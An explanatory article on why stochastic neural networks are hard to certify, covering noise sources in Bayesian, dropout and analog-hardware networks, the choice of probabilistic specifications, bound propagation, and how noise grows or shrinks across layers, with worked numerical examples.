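# Why stochastic neural networks are hard to certify

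## What is a stochastic neural network, and what can a certificate promise about it?

A stochastic neural network is a neural network in which some of the weights or activations are random variables. Unlike an ordinary network, it may return different scores each time it receives the same photograph, so fully describing its output for one input requires a probability distribution. Some designers add the randomness on purpose, because the spread of the outputs gives a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. In other networks, the randomness comes from the hardware. Analog chips, which compute with currents and voltages instead of binary digits, store each weight with a slight error and read it slightly differently every time.

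Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about networks, typically that no small change to a given input can change the network's answer. Such a statement is either true or false for an ordinary network, but for a stochastic network it can be true for some draws of the random numbers and false for others. Researchers must therefore first choose the exact statement to prove, called the specification. A certificate is a proof that the specification holds, or a guaranteed bound on the probability that it holds.

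Hardware noise can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated pretrained models on chips built from resistive memory. One day after programming, the accuracy of the image classifier ViT-B/16 had fallen from 84.5% to 37.4%, and that of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, from 74.4% to 27.0%. Part of the loss came from coarse 6-bit converters, which are not random. Karfakis and Gupta raised the accuracies to 82.9% and 72.2% without retraining, by rearranging the same computation into a form that suits the chip better. These accuracies are measured over whole benchmarks, so they do not show whether one particular input, on one particular chip, is safe.

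### From a fixed layer to a chain of distributions

An ordinary layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to each entry of the result:

σ(Wx + b)

A common choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer is stochastic if W, b or the activation is random. A single input x then has a distribution of possible outputs, and π(y | x) denotes the probability density of output y given input x.

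Suppose a neuron has bias −1 and a random weight w that follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. For the input 2, the quantity 2w − 1 is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so the output has a 2.3% chance of being exactly 0 and otherwise follows the positive part of that normal distribution. The next layer therefore receives an input that is no longer normally distributed.

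Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You’re Unsure*, write the whole network as a chain of such layers. They assume that the noise in each layer is independent of the noise in the others. If p_k(x) is the density of the activations that enter layer k, the density of the activations that leave it is

p_{k+1}(y) = ∫ π_k(y | x) p_k(x) dx

The integral adds up all the ways of arriving at y from an input x, each weighted by how likely the layer was to receive that x. The calculation starts from a distribution p_0 that puts all its weight on a single input, or is spread out if the input is noisy too. Applying the formula once per layer then gives the distribution of the network's output.

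This makes the network a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The step from layer to layer has a simple form when a layer computes F(x) and then adds a random vector with density ρ, a case Venturi works out in *Deep learning with stochastic neural networks*. Then π(y | x) = ρ(y − F(x)), so with Gaussian noise the outputs form a bell curve centred on F(x), the output of the layer without noise. As the noise shrinks to zero, the curve narrows to a spike at F(x), and the chain becomes an ordinary composition of functions.

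The formula is short, but for a layer of 200 neurons the integral runs over 200 dimensions. The weights and the activation function determine whether the spread grows or shrinks.

The independence assumption can also fail. If an unsteady supply voltage disturbs every layer at once, the noise in layer 3 is not independent of the noise in layer 2, and the formula in this form is wrong. The chain also follows only one input at a time. It gives separate output distributions for photographs A and B, but doesn't show whether the same draws cause errors on both, and some specifications depend on that.

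### Where the randomness comes from

In a Bayesian neural network the weights follow a probability distribution learned from data, the posterior p(w | D), where D is the training set. Weight vectors that explain the data well get more probability. To predict, the user averages over them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Practitioners approximate it by fitting a Gaussian or sampling a finite set of weight vectors, as *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) describes. Any certificate then applies to the approximation they use.

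Dropout is a training technique that switches off neurons at random. Most users turn it off once training ends, but some leave it on at prediction time, run the network repeatedly and look at the spread of the answers. This is called Monte Carlo dropout. Each neuron under dropout is either on or off in a given run, so a layer with 128 such neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns.

Noise can also act on the activations. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, studied neural networks made of physical analog components and used two formulas for a neuron whose noiseless output is x:

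additive noise: y = x + √(2D_A) ξ

multiplicative noise: y = x (1 + √(2D_M) ξ)

Here ξ is a standard normal random number, and D_A and D_M set the strength of the additive and multiplicative noise. At D_M = 0.001, the multiplicative noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5% of the signal, so the typical error grows in proportion to the signal. At D_A = 0.0001, the additive noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014 regardless of the signal. Heat in a resistor produces additive noise, but if the same resistor sets the gain of an amplifier, its noise becomes multiplicative.

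Two networks with the same noise strength can behave differently, because the noise may be independent from neuron to neuron or common to a whole layer. *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness* (2024) traces common noise to parts that many neurons share, such as a power supply or a laser, or to changes in temperature. When the next neuron averages its inputs, independent noise largely cancels but common noise does not. A noise model therefore has to specify the joint distribution of all the noise sources, including their correlations, and not just the strength of each.

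Spiking neural networks imitate the pulses of biological neurons, and their neurons can fire with a certain probability. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) describes a model in which each neuron accumulates a potential from incoming pulses and loses part of it at every time step. The model sorts the potential into at most ten levels, each with its own firing probability. Such a network has finitely many states, so a program called a model checker can go through them all and compute, for example, the probability that a given neuron ever fires. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

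Zandian Jazi and colleagues shrink the problem by rounding the weights to a few integers, which cuts the number of states by a factor of about 17 per neuron when the weights range from −3 to 3. But rounding can change whether a neuron reaches its threshold. For example, two incoming pulses of weight 50 fall short of a threshold of 120. After rounding, each weight becomes 2 and the threshold becomes 4, so the same two pulses reach it. A proof about the rounded network can therefore be wrong about the original near the threshold, and their theorem bounds the width of the zone where this can happen.

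### How often the noise changes

Analog chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory cell, which varies with manufacturing and programming. For this kind of variation, it also matters how long one draw of the noise lasts. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) separates write noise, the error made when programming the cell, from read noise, the fluctuation of the cell afterwards. A write error is random to an engineer planning a production line, but it is a fixed defect to the owner of a finished chip.

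*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) gives a detailed noise model. A cell meant to have conductance ĝ ends up at ĝ + σ(ĝ)ξ, where the size of the error σ depends on ĝ, and this error persists through all later use. The simulation also adds fresh read and output noise at every matrix-vector multiplication. The output noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 on a scale from −10 to 10, roughly half a step of the 8-bit converter that reads the result. Because an image network applies the same weights to many patches of one picture, the read and output noise change even within a single run.

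Conductance also drifts over time. In the same model, the conductance after t seconds is the programmed value times ((t + 20)/20)^(−ν), where the exponent ν varies from cell to cell around averages between 0.049 and 0.1. After one day, a cell with ν = 0.05 retains about 66% of its conductance, and a cell with ν = 0.1 retains about 43%. A single correction factor for the whole chip can compensate for the average loss but not for the differences between cells.

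Other models make the same split between time scales. Each simulated device in *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) has its own randomly chosen characteristics and also fluctuates from cycle to cycle. In *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025), the noise takes new values for each input image.

We call noise one-time if its values are set once per model or chip and then stay fixed, and per-run if it takes new values at every run or more often. Hardware usually has both. A Bayesian network can have either, depending on how people use it. With the same posterior, an engineer who samples one weight vector and ships it creates one-time noise, while a server that samples new weights for every query creates per-run noise.

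### Bounds, estimates and certificates

Bound propagation is the basic tool for proving something about a network without trying every input. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, from limits on the inputs and weights. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues adapted it to networks in which both the weights and the inputs vary.

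Suppose a neuron has bias 0.5, an input x between −1 and 2, and a weight w between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest and largest values of wx occur at corners of the rectangle formed by these two ranges. The products at the four corners are −0.8, 1.6, −1.2 and 2.4, so wx lies between −1.2 and 2.4. Adding the bias gives a range of −0.7 to 2.9, which becomes 0 to 2.9 after ReLU. This is then the input range for the next layer, where the same procedure applies. A weight box is a set of weight vectors in which each weight ranges over its own interval, like 0.8 to 1.2 here.

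The result holds for every weight in the box and every input in the range, and so far it involves no probability. If w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, it falls in the box 95.4% of the time, so with probability at least 95.4% one draw of this neuron stays at or below 2.9 on all inputs between −1 and 2. The exact probability is 97.7%, because weights below 0.8 also keep the output at or below 2.9. The bound is therefore true but a little pessimistic. Verification researchers call a method sound if it never certifies a false statement, though it may fail to certify a true one.

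Most published numbers about noisy networks are weaker than a certificate. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026), for example, studies analog chips whose stored weights fade over weeks. It estimates an image classifier's accuracy from 500 simulations, each with its own random drift. This estimate shows how the classifier tends to perform, but gives no guarantee about draws that the simulations missed.

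Random samples can support a statistical guarantee. Suppose that 500 independent draws of a network all satisfy some requirement. If the true failure probability were above about 1.4%, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 draws would be less than one in a thousand. We can therefore certify with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 1.4%. The 1.4% is a bound on how often the network fails, while the 99.9% accounts for the possibility of an unlucky sample.

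In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues give bounds for Bayesian networks that are valid with probability 1, whereas earlier methods gave bounds that were valid with probability 1 − δ for some chosen δ. They argue that statistical bounds may not be enough where safety is critical. Both kinds of certificate assume the noise model is correct, so one could reply that at 99.9999% confidence, a wrong noise model is a more likely cause of trouble than sampling error.

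### Four things to prove

Three of the four specifications below use a set S of safe outputs, and the one on tail risk uses a numerical loss instead. For a classifier, S contains the outputs in which the correct class scores higher than every other class. T is a set of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The network with weights w is f_w, and w can stand for any random quantity inside the network, including activation noise.

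The simplest specification bounds the failure probability at one input x:

P_w( f_w(x) ∉ S ) ≤ δ

If this holds for every x in T, a new draw of the network fails on any given input in T with probability at most δ.

Probabilistic robustness puts the whole input set inside the probability:

P_w( for all x in T, f_w(x) ∈ S ) ≥ η

It is the share of draws that are safe on all of T at once. Wicker and colleagues introduced it as probabilistic safety in a 2020 paper. Their example is a small regression network that learned the curve y = x³ from noisy data. T is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, S is the interval from −5 to 5, and the task is to bound the probability that a sampled curve stays inside S across all of T. Their method computes the bound by collecting weight boxes like the one above.

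Decision robustness ignores individual draws and looks at the averaged prediction. For a classifier, it requires that

for all x in T, the right class has the highest value of E_w[ softmax(f_w(x)) ]

where E_w is the average over the randomness and softmax is the function that turns raw scores into class probabilities. Berrada and colleagues stress that the average must run over the probabilities and not over the raw scores, because that is how people use Bayesian networks. It can change the answer. Let three equally likely draws favour the right class over the only wrong one by 2, 2 and −7 points of raw score. The average is −1, which points to the wrong class. The corresponding probabilities of the right class are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.001, with an average of 0.59, and the decision is correct.

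In one example from Wicker and colleagues, a Bayesian network has to tell speed limit signs from warning signs. They prove that the averaged probability of "speed limit" is at least 0.81 for every image within 2/255 per pixel of one 50 km/h sign, so no image in that set can flip the decision. They also certify that the network stays unsure on a whole set of images around a nonsense sign, by proving that the averaged probability of each class stays below 0.75.

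The last specification deals with how bad the failures are. Let L be a loss, such as a vehicle's distance from its lane in metres. The value-at-risk at level β is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least β. The conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is roughly the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, uses a formula that in its basic form is

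CVaR_ε(L) = min over β of { β + E[ max(L − β, 0) ] / ε }

where β is simply a number to minimise over. A tail-risk specification requires this quantity to stay below a limit c for every input in T. Imagine two steering networks that are on course in 99% of draws. In the remaining 1%, one of them is off by 1 metre and the other by 50. Their failure probabilities are the same, and so is their value-at-risk at the 95% level, which is zero. Over the worst 5% of cases their CVaRs are 0.2 metres and 10 metres.

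Kishida applies the measure to networks with fixed weights and random inputs, but the definition requires only a random loss, so it also applies when the weights are random. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) shows how to compute upper bounds on both risk measures from N observed runs, at a chosen confidence level. If the loss is positive exactly when the output is unsafe, proving that CVaR_ε(L) ≤ 0 also proves that the failure probability is at most ε.

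### Why the order of "for all inputs" and "with high probability" matters

The formulas for failure probability and probabilistic robustness differ mainly in whether "for all x in T" is outside or inside the probability. Moving it can change the probability by as much as 1.

Suppose a network has 100 possible inputs. Before use, a random draw selects one of them, each with equal probability, and the network answers wrongly on that input and correctly on the other 99. The failure probability on any given input is 1%, but every draw fails on one input, so the probability that a draw is safe on all inputs is zero. Decision robustness still holds by a wide margin, because the probability of the right answer, averaged over draws, is 0.99 on every input.

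A failure rate of 1% per input is compatible with very different networks:

| How the failures fall | Failure probability at each slot | Draws that are safe on all 100 slots |
|---|---|---|
| One random slot fails in every draw | 1% | 0% |
| Each slot fails independently of the others | 1% | 36.6% |
| One draw in 100 fails on every slot, the rest on none | 1% | 99% |

Wicker and colleagues note that probabilistic robustness can never exceed the smallest single-input probability of safety. In the table that ceiling is 99%, and only the bottom row reaches it. Probabilistic robustness also has a floor, because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. With 100 slots at 1% each, that sum is 100%, so the floor is zero. The floor is useless for a continuous set of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of a photograph. For example, if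 each draw of a network fails at a single random point of an interval, the failure probability at any given point is zero, yet no draw is safe everywhere.

All three networks in the table have the same output distribution for each slot, so the chain formula cannot distinguish them. The general specification of Berrada and colleagues is a condition on the output distribution for each allowed input distribution. It covers failure probability and decision robustness, but no condition of this type can express probabilistic robustness, because it would give the same result for all three networks.

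### Which specification fits which noise

With one-time noise, the 100-slot network behaves like a chip with a permanent flaw in one slot. Its owner might go years without using that slot, or might need it every day and get a wrong answer each time. Running the chip three times and taking a majority vote doesn't help, since the flaw is the same each time. An attacker can find the flaw in at most 100 tries and then exploit it repeatedly. The right thing to certify for such noise is probabilistic robustness, which is the fraction of manufactured chips that are safe on all of T. Certifying the failure probability at each input is enough only if inputs arrive at random, nobody searches for bad ones, and an occasional error is tolerable.

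Redundancy does help if it comes from separate chips. If three independently made 100-slot chips each have one bad slot and vote on the answer, the vote is wrong only on a slot that is bad in at least two of them. The three bad slots are all different with probability 0.99 × 0.98, so tripling the hardware raises probabilistic robustness from zero to about 97%.

With per-run noise, the same network is far less alarming because the bad slot moves at every run. An attacker who cannot see the noise in advance gains nothing by choosing the slot, and every query has a 1% chance of failing. Probabilistic robustness is still zero, but it is too strict here, because it requires one draw to be safe on all 100 inputs when each draw is used on only one. The suitable specification is a bound on the failure probability that holds for every input in T. Repeated use needs a separate calculation, since the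 chance of at least one failure over 100 independent runs is 63%. A majority vote over three runs now reduces the failure rate per query to about 3 in 10,000.

Decision robustness is the appropriate guarantee for systems that average over many draws before they answer, but the certificate covers the exact average, while a real system averages over perhaps a few dozen samples. Where a rare failure may be much worse than a common one, a limit on CVaR can replace the limit on failure probability. For one-time noise, the loss used in the CVaR should be the worst loss over all of T, for the same reason as before.

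A real analog chip has programming errors that stay and read noise that does not, so it needs both kinds of statement, one inside the other. Writing c for the chip's permanent errors and r for the noise of a single run, a sensible specification is

P_c( for all x in T, P_r( f_{c,r}(x) ∉ S ) ≤ δ ) ≥ η

With η = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this means that at least 99% of chips fail on at most one run in a thousand, whichever input from T they receive. The specification also has to fix the age of the chip or cover a range of ages, because conductances drift and a chip that meets the requirement an hour after programming may no longer meet it after a month.

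## Does noise grow or shrink as it passes through the layers?

Papers on noisy hardware often claim that a small error in an early layer cascades, with each later layer enlarging it until the output is badly wrong. *ABNAT* (2026), a study of transformers on analog chips, gives the usual reason, which is that a transformer builds its representations layer upon layer, so the errors of individual layers "accumulate rather than cancel".

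Whether an error can grow depends partly on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Norms above one allow exponential growth but do not guarantee it, because they measure the effect on the worst possible disturbance, and random noise rarely points in that direction. A layer that triples one disturbance may shrink most others, and its typical effect depends on averages over the weights.

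### What one layer does to the noise

Take a layer of N neurons whose outputs carry additive noise of variance v. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these outputs, with weights W_1 to W_N. If the noise is independent from neuron to neuron, the variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

Var = v Σ W_j² = v · N η

where η is the mean of the squared weights. If the noise is shared, so that all N neurons have the same error at the same moment, the weights add up before the squaring:

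Var = v (Σ W_j)² = v · N² μ²

where μ is the mean weight. With two weights of 1 and −1, the next neuron doubles the variance of independent noise and cancels shared noise completely. If both weights are 1, it doubles the first and quadruples the second. With N equal weights of 1/N, independent noise keeps only 1/N of its variance, and shared noise passes unchanged.

In their 2021 study, Semenova and colleagues derived both factors and similar terms for multiplicative noise. They calculated η and μ over the whole weight matrix, which is a rough simplification for shared noise. If the weights are random and average zero over the matrix, the factor N²μ² is zero, but the weights of any single neuron rarely sum to exactly zero, and the square of their sum averages Nη. Simulations in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* fit this, as the variance from shared additive noise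 differed greatly among the ten output neurons. The simulations also included two digit classifiers with test accuracies of 92.3% and 92.1%. Under shared noise of the same strength, their output variances differed by orders of magnitude.

After the sum comes the activation function f. Small noise covers only a short stretch of the curve, which is nearly straight there, so f multiplies the variance by the squared slope f′(a)² at the noiseless input a. For independent noise, one full step from layer to layer therefore multiplies the variance by a gain of about

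g = N η · (mean of f′²)

Suppose every layer has the same gain g and adds fresh noise of variance v. After L layers, the total variance is v(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)). With 30 layers, this is about 5v for g = 0.8, 30v for g = 1 and 1,180v for g = 1.2. At g = 0.8, the last few layers supply nearly all of the noise at the output. At g = 1.2, the first layer alone contributes about 198v, while the last contributes only v. In this simple model, the cascade claim is equivalent to g being greater than one.

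### Steep and flat activation functions

To isolate the effect of the activation function, Semenova and colleagues first studied networks in which all weights of a layer equal 1/N. The signal enters through a single noisy neuron, which passes the same error to every neuron in the next layer. Equal weights preserve this shared noise and average away almost all the independent noise, so only the slope remains in the recursion. With S_n for the variance of the weighted sums in layer n, it reads

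S_n = [f′]² · S_{n−1}

Their activation function was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 1/2 + α(x − 1/2) / (2√(1 + α²(x − 1/2)²))

The curve is steepest at x = 1/2, where its slope is α/2. For α up to 2, the slope never exceeds one, so the noise cannot build up. Above 2, the recursion predicts growth for signals near the middle of the curve. In simulations of a 12-layer network, the variance stayed almost the same from layer to layer at α = 2. At α = 3, it rose steeply at first and then leveled off. With a larger α, the variance reached a higher limit in fewer layers.

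The recursion puts no upper limit on the variance. At α = 3 the steepest slope is 1.5, so the variance would grow 2.25-fold per layer, and a starting value of 0.0002 would reach 0.67 after ten layers. But a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. The straight-line approximation fails well before that point, because the noise pushes the neurons onto the flat ends of the curve. Semenova and colleagues added terms up to the fifteenth order to follow their simulations at α = 3.

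They conclude that noise accumulation is generally bounded. The flat ends of the sigmoid explain why, but this explanation doesn't extend to ReLU, which has no flat end on its positive side. Bounded variance also doesn't guarantee that a neuron carries information, since one that jumps between 0 and 1 at random carries none and has a variance of only 0.25.

The threshold α = 2 applies to uniform weights. For trained networks, the recursion of Semenova and colleagues keeps the factor N η, so the whole product g has to stay below one, not just the slope. They tested this version on three trained networks: one that classified digits, one that classified clothing and one that predicted a chaotic time series. It predicted the signal-to-noise ratio at the output well. Each network had only two hidden layers, so the evidence that noise levels off with depth comes from the networks with uniform weights.

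### Noise in one layer at a time

In *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026), Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova tested whether noise does more harm in earlier layers. They trained small networks without noise on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Then they added independent Gaussian noise to one hidden layer at a time, with new values for every neuron and every image. The hidden neurons used the standard sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is at most 1/4. In one set of tests they added the noise to each neuron's output, after the activation function, and in another they added it to the neuron's input, before the activation function.

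A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons recognised about 94% of the test digits. Additive noise after the activation had little effect up to an intensity of D = 0.01, but reduced accuracy to 31.6% at D = 1. Multiplicative noise began to reduce accuracy noticeably only around D = 0.1, and accuracy was 47.8% at D = 1. Multiplicative noise is milder here because its size is proportional to the neuron's output, which is always below 1.

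D = 1 is an extreme setting, because the additive noise then has a standard deviation of 1.41, more than the full range of the signal it disturbs. *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification* (Semenova and Brunner, 2024) reports that the strongest noise in the optical hardware behind these models was around D = 0.001. In the paper's 20-neuron network, accuracy hardly changed below D = 0.02.

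Noise before the activation did much less damage than noise after it, especially when it was additive. The sigmoid shrinks the noise, so an input error of 1.41 changes the output by at most 0.35. Multiplicative noise before the activation did more harm than additive noise, probably because a weighted sum can be much larger than 1 and the multiplicative error grows with it.

In networks with two or three hidden layers, noise injected after the activation reduced accuracy more when it entered at an earlier layer. This supports the cascade claim, but the ranking of layers by lost accuracy changed when Maksimov and colleagues put additive noise before the activation in the network with three hidden layers.

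### A calculation that gives the wrong order

Maksimov and colleagues attribute the damage from noise in early layers to the weights. In their network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the factors N η for the three weight matrices after the first hidden layer are 13.3, 17.0 and 23.8, with a product of about 5,400. All three exceed one, so noise from the first hidden layer should grow at every step.

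This product leaves out the slopes. On its way to the output scores, noise from the first hidden layer passes through two more layers of sigmoids, each of which divides a neuron's variance by at least 16. That reduces 5,400 to at most about 21. Noise from the last hidden layer passes through no further sigmoid and keeps its full factor of 23.8. The same calculation for all layers, and for a wider network from the same study, gives these upper limits:

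| Hidden layer with noise | Three layers of 20 neurons | Layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 1.2 |
| Second | 25 | 2.2 |
| Third | 23.8 | 6.8 |

According to the table, first-layer noise should matter slightly less than third-layer noise in the narrow network and several times less in the wide one. In the experiments, first-layer noise mattered more in both networks.

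The most important omission is correlation. Every neuron in the second hidden layer receives the noise of all 20 neurons in the first, so the errors of the second layer have common causes even though the original noise was independent. The variance of a weighted sum of outputs y_j with correlated errors has two parts:

Var = Σ W_j² Var(y_j) + Σ_{j≠k} W_j W_k Cov(y_j, y_k)

The factor N η covers only the first part. Suppose one error with variance 1 reaches two neurons through weights of 1, and a third neuron adds their outputs, also with weights of 1. Ignoring activation functions, the third neuron's error is twice the original, so its variance is 4, while the factor N η gives 2. If the third neuron instead subtracts one output from the other, the variance is 0, but the factor still gives 2.

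In a network with random weights, the positive and negative terms in the second part cancel on average. Training adapts each layer to the ones before it, so the terms may not cancel in a trained network. With 20 neurons in a layer, correlation can raise the variance up to 20-fold at a single step, or reduce it to zero. Correlation affects the figures for the first two layers but not the 23.8, because noise from the last hidden layer goes through only one weighted sum. Semenova, Porte and colleagues had already described the extreme case in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019), where noise from a single input neuron is shared by the rest of the network.

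The calculation also assumes that the noise is small. At D = 1, noise from the first hidden layer gives the weighted sums in the second a standard deviation of about 5.2. A standard sigmoid covers most of its range between inputs of −2 and 2, so each neuron in the second layer outputs a value near 0 or 1 almost at random. Its variance remains below 0.25, but its output hardly depends on the image, and later layers receive little information about it. Noise in the last hidden layer enters after the network has done most of its processing.

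Even an exact output variance would not be enough to calculate the accuracy. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so an error that shifts all ten scores equally doesn't change its choice. That is why Semenova and Brunner found in 2024 that shared additive noise in the output layer had almost no effect. The full weight matrices would show how much each omission contributes, but Maksimov and colleagues published only the means and mean squares of the weights.

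### Wider layers, copied neurons and noisy training

Maksimov and colleagues repeated the tests with hidden layers of 10 neurons, of 30 neurons, and of 350, 250 and 200 neurons. The wider networks were more robust, though noise in earlier layers still did more harm than noise in later ones. In the widest network, the factors N η after the first hidden layer fell to 8.9, 5.1 and 6.8. If a layer doubles in size and the mean square of its weights stays the same, N η doubles, so the benefit of width depends on the weights getting smaller as the layer grows.

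Pooling replaces each neuron with m copies that receive the same input, and averages their outputs. This gives the benefit of width without retraining. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (Semenova and Brunner, 2022) shows that pooling divides the variance of independent noise by m. Maksimov and colleagues cite the same work for a reduction by m², but the average of m independent errors has 1/m of the variance of a single error. For noise after the activation, a pooled layer at noise intensity D therefore behaves exactly like the original layer at D/m.

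In the 2026 tests, pools of three neurons clearly improved accuracy but did not fully restore it when the noise came after the activation. The gain was smallest for noise in early layers. When the noise came before the activation, pools of three brought accuracy almost back to the noise-free level. Semenova and Brunner used pools of up to 20 neurons in 2024, and with pools of ten their network withstood independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

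Pooling does not reduce shared noise, because all the copies have the same error. To cancel shared additive noise, Semenova and Brunner add a "ghost neuron" to the layer. It has the same shared noise as the other neurons but receives no signal, and its connection to each neuron in the next layer has a weight of −Σ W_j, which cancels the shared error exactly. However, the ghost neuron also adds its own independent noise. With 100 equal weights of 1/100, the variance that independent noise causes in the next neuron rises from 0.01 to 1.01 times that of a single noisy neuron. In the 2024 version, the ghost neuron also added a constant error, because a sigmoid with zero input outputs 0.5. A large negative input fixed this by bringing its output close to zero.

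Training with noise can also change the weights so that they suppress it. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, trained digit classifiers with different kinds of internal noise. After training with shared additive noise, accuracy hardly depended on that noise, even at higher intensities than in training. Weights would have this effect, for example, if those into each output neuron had the same sum, because shared noise would then shift all the scores equally.

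### Order and chaos in wide random networks

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise theory for very wide networks with random, untrained weights. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias from one with variance σ_b². The weighted sums in a wide layer are then close to normal, so two numbers are enough to describe each layer: the mean square of the sums, q, and the correlation between the sums for two different inputs, c. Physicists call this kind of approximation mean-field theory, because it replaces many individual units with their average behaviour.

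Whether two almost identical inputs move together or apart depends on

χ = σ_w² · E[ f′(√q z)² ]

where z is a standard normal random number and q has settled to its long-run value. Since σ_w² is N times the mean square weight, χ is the gain g again, with the slope averaged over a normal distribution. If χ is below one, the network is in the ordered regime, where the two inputs become more alike at each layer until the network responds identically to both. If χ is above one, it is in the chaotic regime. A tiny difference then grows from layer to layer until the two responses are only partly correlated. A single small disturbance in an early layer acts like a second input very close to the first, so it dies out in the ordered regime and cascades in the chaotic one.

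The critical line χ = 1 separates the two regimes, and information about the input passes through the most layers there. At χ = 0.9, the gap between c and its final value shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 9.5 layers. At χ = 0.99, the same reduction takes about 100 layers.

This changes when every layer adds fresh noise. Schoenholz and colleagues show that even a tiny amount of dropout removes the critical line if each run switches off its own random set of neurons. Two runs on the same input then drift apart, and their correlation settles below one. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) points out in *Dropout Universality* that identical inputs stay identical if both runs switch off the same neurons. In hardware, the first case corresponds to per-run noise and the second to one-time noise. Fernandez Sarmiento also calculates how far information travels when dropout is weak and the network starts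 on the critical line. Doubling the number of layers that information survives requires cutting dropout to about a quarter of its original level with a smooth activation function, and to about an eighth with ReLU.

Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, extended the theory to ReLU networks with many kinds of noise. Without biases, additive noise of variance s² gives

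q_l = σ_w² (q_{l−1}/2 + s²)

The usual starting value for ReLU networks is σ_w² = 2, which keeps q constant when there is no noise. With noise, every layer adds 2s², so q grows linearly, by 100s² over 50 layers, and never settles. Pretorius and colleagues conclude that no critical setting exists for additive noise of any strength. Smaller weights stop this growth, but they multiply the input's contribution to q by σ_w²/2 at every layer, until only noise remains. In a tanh network, whose activations stay between −1 and 1, q always settles.

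With multiplicative noise, q can still be kept constant across layers. If the random factor has mean 1 and mean square μ₂, the recursion without biases is q_l = σ_w² μ₂ q_{l−1}/2, so setting σ_w² = 2/μ₂ keeps q constant. For dropout that keeps 60% of the neurons, σ_w² should be 1.2. With the usual value of 2, q would grow about 27,000-fold over 20 layers.

A network can keep q constant and still lose the information in its signal. When dropout switches off one neuron in ten, the correlation formula of Pretorius and colleagues has its fixed point at about 0.63, and the correlation between two runs comes close to that value within about ten layers. The correlation between two runs on the same image therefore never falls below 0.63, so the noise is bounded. But runs on different images converge to the same correlation, so deep in the network, two runs on one picture of a cat differ as much as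 a run on a cat and a run on a dog.

### How training separates signal from noise

Noise can shrink relative to the signal as it passes through a trained network. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) injected Gaussian noise into VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The noise vector was 10% as long as the activation vector it was added to. They measured the error in each later layer relative to the signal there, and it fell rapidly with depth.

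Their explanation is that the signal lies along directions that the weight matrices stretch strongly, while the noise spreads over all directions. Consider a layer with 100 dimensions that triples the first one and shrinks the other 99 by a factor of ten. The layer multiplies the squared length of a signal along the first dimension by 9. Noise of variance s² in every dimension has an expected squared length of 100s² before the layer and about 10s² after it. The squared noise therefore falls 90-fold relative to the squared signal, even though the layer's spectral norm is 3. A bound that multiplies spectral norms assumes that the disturbance lies along the most stretched direction at every layer, and in this layer such a disturbance would triple.

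In newer measurements on language models, disturbances also grow less than the single layers would suggest. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) followed two small Pythia models through their training. Individual layers became more sensitive to disturbances, but the directions one layer stretched lined up less and less with the directions the next layer stretched, so the whole stack stretched disturbances only moderately. The tests used contexts of 16 tokens, so the results may not carry over to large models with long texts. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) analysed three production-scale language models and found that training concentrates disturbances in a small fraction of the dimensions. The remaining noise is strongly correlated, and its effect depends on whether later layers read from those dimensions.

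These results show that *ABNAT*'s argument from layered structure is insufficient, because errors in a layered network can shrink as well as grow. They do not refute *ABNAT* itself, which deals with persistent errors in the weights of analog chips.

### When an early error does cascade

Noise from early layers dominates the output if the gain per layer, including the effect of correlations, stays above one for many layers while the noise is still small. With a bounded activation function, the noise stops growing in absolute size when the neurons saturate, though the signal may be lost by then; ReLU has no such limit. To affect accuracy, the noise must also grow faster than the signal and change the differences between class scores.

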